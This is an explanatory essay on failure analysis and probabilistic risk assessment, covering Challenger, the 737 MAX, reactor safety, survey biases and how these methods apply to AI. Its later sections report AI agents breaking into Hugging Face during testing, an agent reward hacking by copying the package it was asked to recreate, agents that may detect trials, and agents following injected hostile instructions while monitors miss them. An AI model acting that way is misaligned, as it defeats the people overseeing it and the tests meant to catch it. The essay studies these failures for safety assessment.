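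Shebl and colleagues recommend keeping the meeting but no longer centring the exercise on the scores. Their results partly support this, since the two teams agreed on the steps of the process but disagreed on the scores. However, the teams also disagreed on most of the failures, and dropping the scores wouldn't fix that.

### From Apollo to the critical items list

According to NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment, an early Apollo estimate of the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back was so low that the agency stopped making such calculations until after 1986 and relied on FMEA instead. NASA calls this story a legend, so its details are uncertain.

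One surviving estimate from the period can be checked. The estimate was that NASA would lose 30 astronauts before it brought three home, even if every system worked at least as well as any before it. With crews of three, that means ten crews lost for each one that returns, or a success rate of about 1 in 11. NASA then sent nine crews to the Moon, and all of them returned. If the estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been less than one in a billion.

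The estimate was therefore far too pessimistic about the missions NASA flew, though it may have been less wrong about the missions NASA would have flown without the estimate. NASA worked intensely to improve safety after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, and people who expect a disaster work harder to prevent it. Assessors of AI face the same difficulty, because a forecast of catastrophe will look wrong if it leads people to prevent the catastrophe.

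NASA's engineers used FMEA to draw up a critical items list for the Space Shuttle. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and Criticality 1R if a backup would have to fail too. NASA could fly with a Criticality 1 part only if managers signed a waiver explaining why the risk was acceptable.

The list recorded how bad a failure would be but not how likely it was. Pate-Cornell and Dillon (2001) point out that an unlikely Criticality 1 failure can matter less than the joint failure of several redundant parts. Suppose a Criticality 1 part fails once in 100,000 flights, while each of two parallel parts fails once in 100 flights, and in a tenth of those cases the same cause disables both. The pair then fails about once in 1,000 flights, a hundred times as often as the Criticality 1 part. Pate-Cornell and Dillon regard FMEA as a first step towards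 a probabilistic assessment, which NASA had not gone on to do.

### The booster joint on the list

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how much NASA already knew about the joint.

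NASA originally listed the joint as Criticality 1R, assuming that the second ring would hold if the first failed. Tests then showed that the joint could open slightly under pressure at ignition, so the second ring might not seal. In December 1982 NASA moved the joint to Criticality 1 and listed the effect of a failure as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. Managers signed a waiver the following March, and the Shuttle kept flying.

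Cold also affected both rings at once, because it makes rubber stiff and slow to seal. NASA now teaches its analysts about such common-cause failures. Its *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two similar valves on parallel lines, which are much more likely to fail together than you would expect from their separate failure rates.

Engineers found erosion on an O-ring after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, and after several later flights. Managers treated each safe return as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that the rings were not designed to erode at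 all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. Similarly, a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam doesn't show that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' initial objection.

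The main mistake was in how managers acted on the FMEA, which had listed the joint's failure with the right effect and the highest severity. Its ranking was less useful, because the joint shared the top class with hundreds of other items and nothing marked it as the most urgent. But a better ranking might not have helped, since managers had an explicit warning about this joint and waived it.

A probability that depended on temperature could have been more useful than any ranking. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used records available before Challenger's launch to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F, close to the temperature that morning, and about 2% at 60°F. Neither the critical items list nor an overall probability for the Shuttle could have shown how much waiting for a warmer day would reduce the risk.

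### One in 100,000 or one in 100

Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a Shuttle flight was to end in disaster. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, and working engineers gave figures around 1 in 100. Feynman questioned the managers' "fantastic faith in the machinery", because at 1 in 100,000 NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger did little to settle whether the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% on the engineers' estimate and nearly 100% on the managers'. The loss of the 25th flight settled the disagreement, because at least one loss in 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely on the engineers' estimate (about 22%) as on the managers' (0.025%).

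After the accident, NASA gradually adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the events in each accident sequence into an overall probability. The agency considers the method most useful for complex systems with rare, severe accidents, and for chains of events that seem minor individually. NASA still requires FMEA as well.

Towards the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts applied their model to the early flights and estimated a risk of roughly 1 in 10 per flight, compared with about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If this estimate is right, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. However, the chance of 24 safe flights at that level of risk is only about 8%. Either NASA was lucky or the model overstates the early risk, which is possible because the analysts knew about both Shuttle accidents when they built it. Over the whole programme,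 NASA lost two of 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' figure.

The engineers had no large model in 1986, but they worked on the machine they were judging and knew how often rockets fail. So an informal estimate can be good when it comes from people with relevant experience. The managers also had access to the flight record, but their estimate served a different purpose, since a much higher probability of failure would have been hard to reconcile with sending a schoolteacher into space. Nobody has experience with AI equivalent to the engineers' experience with rockets, so it is harder to tell which group resembles the engineers.

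Calculated probabilities for new systems tend to leave out what their designers don't yet know. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, propose adding an explicit margin to allow for this. The margin resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, and the size of both is hard to judge when there is little operating experience.

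### A severity rating that depended on the pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pitched too high. Boeing's safety analysts rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". In aviation, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion.

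The rating assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch the system off. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but hadn't included a faulty sensor as the cause. On a real flight, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and produced alerts about airspeed and altitude, so pilots had to work out what was happening amid several alarms.

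Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading activated the flight-control software MCAS. Boeing's analysis had included this failure but underrated its severity, because the analysts assumed that pilots would correct it and rated only the effects that remained. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts a failure could produce would affect pilots' responses.

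Boeing's document was a functional hazard assessment, which starts from functions rather than parts, but an FMEA's severity ratings come from the same kind of judgement. The severity of 6 in the electricity operator's row B depends on a similar assumption about manual control. To test it, the operator would have to make the alarm software fail in a realistic exercise, with phones ringing and misleading readings on the screens, because having staff practise manual control in calm conditions would repeat Boeing's mistake.

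### The reactor study and its critics

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. It modelled two American reactors using event trees, which follow an initial fault forward through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees, which trace each system's failure back to its causes. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

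The study's most useful finding was that small leaks, ordinary operating disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes, because they were much more frequent. Regulators had concentrated on the large break, and an FMEA with a severity column would also have put it near the top. The analysts needed probabilities to show that lesser faults, in combination, deserved more attention.

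In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. There was little data on failures, and the analysts had no good way to estimate how often one cause would disable several safety systems. The group still wanted regulators to use the study's method more widely, particularly to decide which safety problems to work on first. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the criticism and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

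Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. It was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident the study had warned regulators about.

The accident is a weaker test of the 1 in 20,000 estimate. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a core melt by that date. A melt after so few reactor-years is some evidence that the estimate was too low. But a partial melt is not quite the event the study had counted, and Three Mile Island had a different design from either of the two reactors in the model. The study was useful for deciding what to fix, but its estimate of the total risk was doubtful, much as the Lewis group had said.

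### Faults in the table, the number and the organisation

Several of these failures had more than one source, and the remedies differ.

| Case | Fault in the failure analysis | Fault in the probability | Fault in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital antibiotics | Omitted doses not listed; ratings varied by team | – | Teams relied on their own experience |
| Apollo | – | Far too pessimistic | Gave up calculating instead of improving the estimate |
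| Challenger | Hundreds of items in one top class | Managers' figure about 1,000 times too low | Waived the warning; objection didn't reach the top |
| 737 MAX | Severity assumed that pilots would cope | – | Didn't test the assumption with realistic alarms |
| Reactor Safety Study | – | Uncertainty greatly understated | Regulators were slow to shift attention to small leaks |

The faults in the first column are specific to failure tables, and a team can reduce them. It can use two independent groups, read incident reports, ask what happens if nobody performs a step, and write down every rescue that a severity rating assumes. The Apollo and Shuttle probability estimates were wrong by large factors in opposite directions, so no simple correction, such as multiplying every estimate by ten, would have fixed both. Giving wider ranges and noting which evidence could change the estimates would have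 been more honest.

Better analysis would not have fixed the organisational faults. NASA's managers launched even though the failure table had a correct entry and their engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. Criticality 1 items needed a waiver, which was meant to force a decision, but the managers who wanted to fly could grant it themselves. An AI company has the same arrangement if its own executives can waive its highest-rated failure modes.

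## Combining separate risks into one probability

The electricity operator's board can't tell from a table of ratings how likely a regional blackout is. If the team instead estimates a probability for each failure, it can combine them by multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each route to a blackout, then adding the probabilities of the separate routes and subtracting any overlap.

Suppose attackers expose one of the agents to hostile text in 20% of years. In the red team's trial, the agents followed 6% of hostile instructions, and the alerts missed 7 of the 12 they followed (58%). If every missed attack causes a regional blackout, the annual probability of a blackout from an attack is 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.58, or about 0.7%. If the agents also have a 1% annual chance of causing a blackout without an attacker, the total is about 1.7%. Fault trees like those in the Reactor Safety Study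 show such calculations in a diagram.

Each probability in the multiplication has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 58%, for example, applies only to attacks that the agents have already followed. The arithmetic is simple, but people still have to list the routes and estimate the probabilities and the overlap, and the result may be no better than a direct guess at the total.

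### Missing branches

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start. They describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants imagined 100 starting failures and divided them among the branches. Others did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches without telling them.

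| Share of failures blamed on | Laypeople, full tree | Laypeople, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 24.8% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 2.5% | – |
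| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

The laypeople with the pruned tree should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", because that branch also had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They put 14.0% there and gave most of the difference to the battery and the fuel system. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures were less likely overall.

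The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, put 21.5% under "all other problems" when they should have put 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the laypeople, which seems harsh because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the correct branch, compared with 16% for the laypeople. There were only 29 mechanics across the two groups, though. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

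Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible reasons why people neglect causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, interpret the remaining categories broadly enough to include them, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The third is a particular concern for AI assessments, because a list of risks from a well-known laboratory or institute looks authoritative. Experts given such a list with a line for "other" will probably assign too little probability to that line.

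The experiment shows that the numbers depended heavily on the diagram. The researchers did not compare anyone's answers with repair records, so the experiment can't show whether the full tree produced accurate numbers.

### The unpacking effect

People usually give an event a higher probability when someone lists its components and they judge each one separately. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this unpacking effect by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions and not to events. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

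P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. The parts of A usually have more support between them than A has as a whole, since a list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

Suppose a forecaster gives "an AI catastrophe by 2050" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 19. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Splitting the catastrophe into cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and loss of control might double its support, which would raise the probability to 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5%. Splitting "no AI catastrophe" into slow progress, strict regulation and successful alignment might instead double the support for no catastrophe, which would lower the probability to 1 ÷ 39, or 2.6%. The forecaster has learned nothing in either case. A questionnaire that lists disasters separately but leaves "no disaster" as a single line will therefore tend to produce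 high probabilities.

Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies. The operator could therefore ask how many of 1,000 similar control rooms would have a blackout next year, though this kind of question makes less sense for human extinction.

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) explains the same pattern as random error. In their model, people estimate a probability by counting examples in memory, and they misread each memory with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is P + d − 2dP. Estimates for very unlikely events are too high on average, because there are many non-examples to misread as examples and few examples to misread as non-examples. When people split an event into n exclusive parts, the sum of their estimates exceeds their estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d on average.

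Even a small error rate has a large effect on the sum of estimates for a long list of risks. Suppose there are 24 mutually exclusive risks with a probability of 0.1% each, so the true total is 2.4%. Suppose also that people misread 1% of examples. They would put the total at about 3.4% on average if asked for it directly, but if asked about each risk separately, they would say about 1.1% each, which adds up to 26%.

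Costello and Watts tested the model by combining people's answers in ways that should make the errors cancel. The combined answers came very close to what probability theory requires, which is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb that ignore probability theory. However, nobody remembers any AI catastrophes to count, so the model may not describe how experts judge their probability.

The longer list gives a better total if people neglect risks that aren't listed, but the direct estimate is better if the increase comes from random error. Under either explanation, the total would rise when people see a list, so the rise alone doesn't show that the new total is more accurate.

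### Tests of decomposed estimates

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived how random errors in the parts affect the combined estimate. Splitting an estimate can help because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the operator thinks the summer is equally likely to be hot or mild, and estimates the chance of a blackout in each case with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a typical error of about 7 points. If both errors come from the same mistaken belief about the grid, the typical error stays at 10.

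Experiments on questions with known answers have had mixed results. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or split into cases as in the example above. The split estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when the students answered again later. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that splitting helped people estimate very large, uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found that splitting did not improve accuracy or calibration when people gave whole probability distributions instead of single numbers.

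In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) tested ways to forecast other people's decisions. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain about three events in the next 30 days, including whether Theresa May would call an election. Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated May's chance of winning and the lowest chance of winning at which she would call an election. The researchers combined those two estimates using four formulas. Three of the formulas were more accurate on average than the direct forecasts, though they seemed to make the best forecasters less accurate.

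The success of these formulas is weaker evidence for decomposition than it looks. One of the three can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, whatever the participants answer. It reduces poor forecasters' large errors simply by pulling their estimates towards 50%, and it would be useless for rare disasters. Gomez and colleagues also let participants revise their direct forecasts after thinking about the parts. Most didn't, but those who did became more accurate, which is better evidence that thinking about the parts helps.

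The most recent test used AI forecasters. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as court rulings and drug approvals. For each, an AI agent wrote three to five narrower questions, which GPT-5 researched and answered. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using those answers, which improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions to check how much luck mattered, the forecasts made with narrower questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples.

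The improvement came entirely from better calibration, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened closer to 30% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Answering the narrower questions also involved extra research, done two days later, so some of the gain may not be due to splitting the question. Gemini 3 Pro used the partial forecasts as background instead of multiplying or adding them. The results from Bosse and colleagues therefore support breaking a problem up before judging it, but not replacing the final judgement with a formula.

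None of these experiments involved very unlikely events. Decomposition should work best when people know more about the parts than about the whole, as the operator does about its alerts and its test server. For an AI catastrophe, people may know as little about some of the parts as they do about the whole.

### The 24 risks in the Delphi study

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new safety measures were taken. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power.

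The probability of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, so the chance of at least one would be 85%. Using the higher figures published for the top five risks and adding the remaining six at their minimum of 5% raises this to 93%. If the risks overlapped completely, so that every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, the total would be only 21.5%. If one catastrophe made the others less likely, the total could exceed the figure for independent risks and approach 100%, because the separate probabilities add up to more than 180%.

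Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about that probability and think the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Their definitions of the risks also make overlap inevitable. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers, another of the top five risks, is mainly a reason other disasters might happen.

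Averaging the experts' estimates for each risk before combining the risks can also overstate the total. Suppose half the experts gave each of 18 independent risks a 1% chance and the other half gave each a 19% chance. The mean for each risk would be 10%, and combining the means would again give 85%. But the first group's estimates imply a 16.5% chance of at least one catastrophe and the second group's imply 97.7%, so the mean of their totals is only 57%. An assessor should combine the risks for each expert first and then average the totals. That isn't possible for the full list of 24 risks in the Delphi study, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. One risk had just 34 raters, so at most 34 people can have rated all 24.

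The answer format may also have raised the individual figures. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%. The averages for most risks are well below 20%, so not all the experts did this. But the people with the pruned car trees also spread their answers over whatever categories they saw, and a survey with four levels of minor harm and one of catastrophe might have produced lower figures than one with several levels of disaster.

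### A direct question about any harmful event

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided having to combine separate risks by asking its panel about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

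The experts also gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two figures gives a probability of about 16% (0.62 × 0.25) that it happens by 2031. This is approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products.

| | Delphi study | Forecasting panel |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest qualifying harm | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights or democracy | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
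| What the question covered | Harm from one risk over five years | Any AI-driven event |
| Who answered | Specialists in each risk | One panel of AI experts for all causes |
| Average | Mean | Median |
| Result | Up to 21.5% for a single risk by late 2030 | About 16% for any cause by 2031 |

The panel's threshold is lower, so its figure should be higher, yet the Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a higher probability than the panel gave all causes together. This is partly because the Delphi figures are means and the panel's are medians. The Delphi experts were also judging their own specialities, which they may have chosen because the danger worried them.

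The definitions probably matter as well. The Delphi experts could count a collapse of democracy that killed nobody and destroyed no property, which would not meet the panel's definition. They may also have added up losses over the five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any single disaster. Only part of that crime involves AI, but gradual harm from AI could reach the Delphi study's financial threshold in the same way.

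The panel's direct question is the better guide for a government that wants to know whether to expect a serious AI accident, because no one has to guess how 24 categories overlap. But an accident on the scale of a bus crash would nearly meet the question's threshold, so the answers are almost no help in estimating the risk of extinction.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The Delphi study listed alternative risks. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead considered a single route to disaster by 2070 and estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

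| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
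| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5% and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of the steps are enough to produce this increase. Raising 65% to 75%, 80% to 92% and 40% to 46% wherever they appear in the table gives a total of 10.4%. It is therefore reasonable to treat the difference between 5% and 10% in such a calculation as well within its margin of error.

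Critics object that multiplying probabilities over many steps pushes the result down. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%, and an author can always add another step. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Critics often cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%. He won the nomination the following year. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the later probabilities should have been well above 50%, because a candidate who has survived four stages is plainly stronger than he looked at the start.

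Random error of the kind Costello and Watts describe would have a similar effect, since it lowers estimates of very likely events. With a 1% error rate, people would judge a step that is 99% likely to be 98% likely on average, and the combined probability of ten such steps would fall from 90% to 82%. The same error rate would change Carlsmith's estimate only from 5.1% to about 5.05%, because most of his steps have middling probabilities. A critic who thinks 5% is far too low needs to show that particular steps should have higher probabilities, perhaps because Carlsmith didn't fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps had already happened.

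Another good reply to the general objection is that people are bad at directly judging the probability of a combination of events. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked participants for the probability that three independent events would all happen. More than half gave, at least once, a higher probability than they had given for the least likely of the three events, and as a group they greatly overestimated the combination. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this mistake. A vivid story about an AI takeover contains many steps, so a direct estimate of its probability may well be too high.

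An author can also use a long chain of steps to argue for either side. Suppose survival requires six things, such as enough time for safety research and honest reporting by companies, and each has a 90% chance. The chance that all six happen is 53%, which implies a 47% chance of disaster. A reader can check whether every step in a chain is necessary. In Carlsmith's case, a disaster caused by people who deliberately use AI as a weapon would bypass several of the steps, so the 5% covers only one kind of AI catastrophe. An assessor can test an estimate by splitting both disaster and survival into steps and checking whether the two totals add up to 100%. If they don't, the assessor needs to revise the steps or their probabilities.

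### Conditional trees

Carlsmith's steps end in 2070, so waiting to see whether they happen doesn't help much with decisions made now. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would change people's minds. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would shift their estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

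Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI systems will do some specified large-scale harm by 2030, and puts the chance of extinction at 5% if that happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall estimate must then be 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%. If the forecaster had earlier said 3%, the estimates contradict each other and one of them needs to change. In 2030, other people can also check whether the forecaster moves to 5% if the harm has happened, or to 0.5% if it hasn't.

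McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the expected change in forecasters' estimates from learning its answer, as a percentage of the expected change from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. A question about an unlikely event scores low even if the event would change the estimates greatly. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

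The method finds better questions, but even the best one would leave most of the uncertainty. The scores also depend on what eight people expect to think in the future, which may differ from what they end up thinking. The study is more useful for finding out why people disagree, since it doesn't test whether anyone's total is accurate. The superforecasters expected to learn most from concrete harms, while the experts also cared about whether developers had aligned advanced AI. A company that wants to convince both groups would need to publish evidence on harms and on alignment.

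### Safeguards that fail together

A total can be too high when risks overlap, as in the Delphi study, and it is too low when safeguards tend to fail together, as in the earlier example of two parallel Shuttle parts.

Engineers often estimate the effect of common-cause failures with a single number, β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from shared causes. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

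βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two safeguards has a 1% chance of failing, and a tenth of those failures come from shared causes that disable both at once, the probability that both fail is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. The total is about eleven times the 0.01% that full independence would give, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures are still independent.

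| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three safeguards. Once a tenth of the failures are shared, a third safeguard helps very little, since it only matters when the first two fail separately. Halving the shared failures would cut the figure for two safeguards to 0.06%, a much larger improvement than adding a third. An AI monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches could easily be near the bottom of the table.

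The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each had failed independently 1% of the time, all five would have failed together once in every 10 billion times they were needed. But the cables that controlled them ran close together, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five systems. Slovic and colleagues use this accident to illustrate one way that experts become overconfident. An engineer who studied the cooling systems one at a time would have had no reason to check whether their cables ran close together.

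The electricity operator's automatic tests and human reviewers have a similar weakness, because a false test report can make both fail. The operator plans to send results directly to the reviewers, which would remove that shared cause of failure but not others, such as a misleading specification that both the tests and the reviewers treat as correct.

For common failures, the operator can measure the overlap. It could plant 200 faults and have the tests and the reviewers look for them separately. Suppose each misses 20, or 10%. If their misses are independent, both should miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss the same 12, the combined failure rate is 6% instead of 1%, and the operator should examine those 12 for a shared cause before adding a third safeguard.

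## What changes when the system is trained and keeps adapting

The operator's trial with planted faults is useful because the tests and reviewers should miss about the same share of real faults as of planted ones. A trial of the agents themselves is harder to interpret because the agents may detect the trial and behave differently.

Engineers who carry out an FMEA usually assume that a system won't do this. They also assume that it consists of separable parts, that a specification defines what counts as failure, that failure rates are fairly stable and that failures are mostly independent. These assumptions hold well enough for a brake pipe but are doubtful for a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its designers wrote. Each of these assumptions failed to some degree in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face,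 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Separable parts

When one of the operator's agents gives a false test report, engineers can't trace the fault to one part and replace it without changing the rest, as they could with a leaking brake pipe in a car. The same network writes the code, reads the documents and reports the results, so retraining it to report honestly could also change how it writes code.

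Failures can also arise from how components interact, even when each one seems to work. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

One failure can also hide another. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early-stage system of AI agents 220 times on sets of audit documents, some with planted errors. Known faults in how the system's stages fitted together had such a large effect that the monitors' results looked the same for documents with planted errors as for clean ones. An analyst who assumed everything else worked, as the single-failure rule allows, would have rated the monitors far too favourably. The study tested only one unfinished system on synthetic documents, and the masking should fade as engineers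 repair the connections between stages.

Analysis by function and by connection still works. One of the monitors checked how the stages fitted together and found the same gap in every run. The electricity operator can keep its separate rows for faulty code and false reports, as long as it retests both after retraining the model to fix either one.

### A specification that defines failure

Analysts can't list the ways a part can fail until they know what it should do. For a pipe, they can find this in the design drawing. But developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well on a measure that is only a stand-in for what they want. The model can therefore score well without doing what the developers want, which they call reward hacking.

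OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent got hold of the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. A table that defined failure as a low score would have counted this as a success.

Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover how an agent reaches an answer. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid, and they consider an agent reliable when it stops and asks a person for information it lacks. This is sensible but takes more work, because someone has to check the steps as well as the result.

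The operator can't write down everything that makes a control program good. Listing what its agents must not do is easier, but the list will be incomplete because agents may find harmful actions that nobody thought to prohibit.

### Stable failure rates

An occurrence rating predicts that failures will continue at about the recorded rate. But a model's failure rate can change as soon as someone gives it different instructions. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the computer systems around it. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. On the published occurrence scale that de Sá reproduces, a 100-fold change separates a 7 from a 3. A rating therefore has to specify the instructions, tools and safeguards as well as the model.

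Rates also change gradually. Pan and colleagues' analysis of self-driving cars covers December 2017 to November 2019. Per mile, Cruise's cars left autonomous mode about 7% less often each month, and Pony AI's about 14% less often, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. At 7% a month, the rate more than halves in a year.

The example also shows that engineers can model a changing rate if they have enough events. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change that an AI system makes to itself as a repair. Engineers would record the version, test it independently and compare failure rates before and after the change. This comparison would work for false test reports but not for regional blackouts, because the operator has had none to compare.

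### Independent failures

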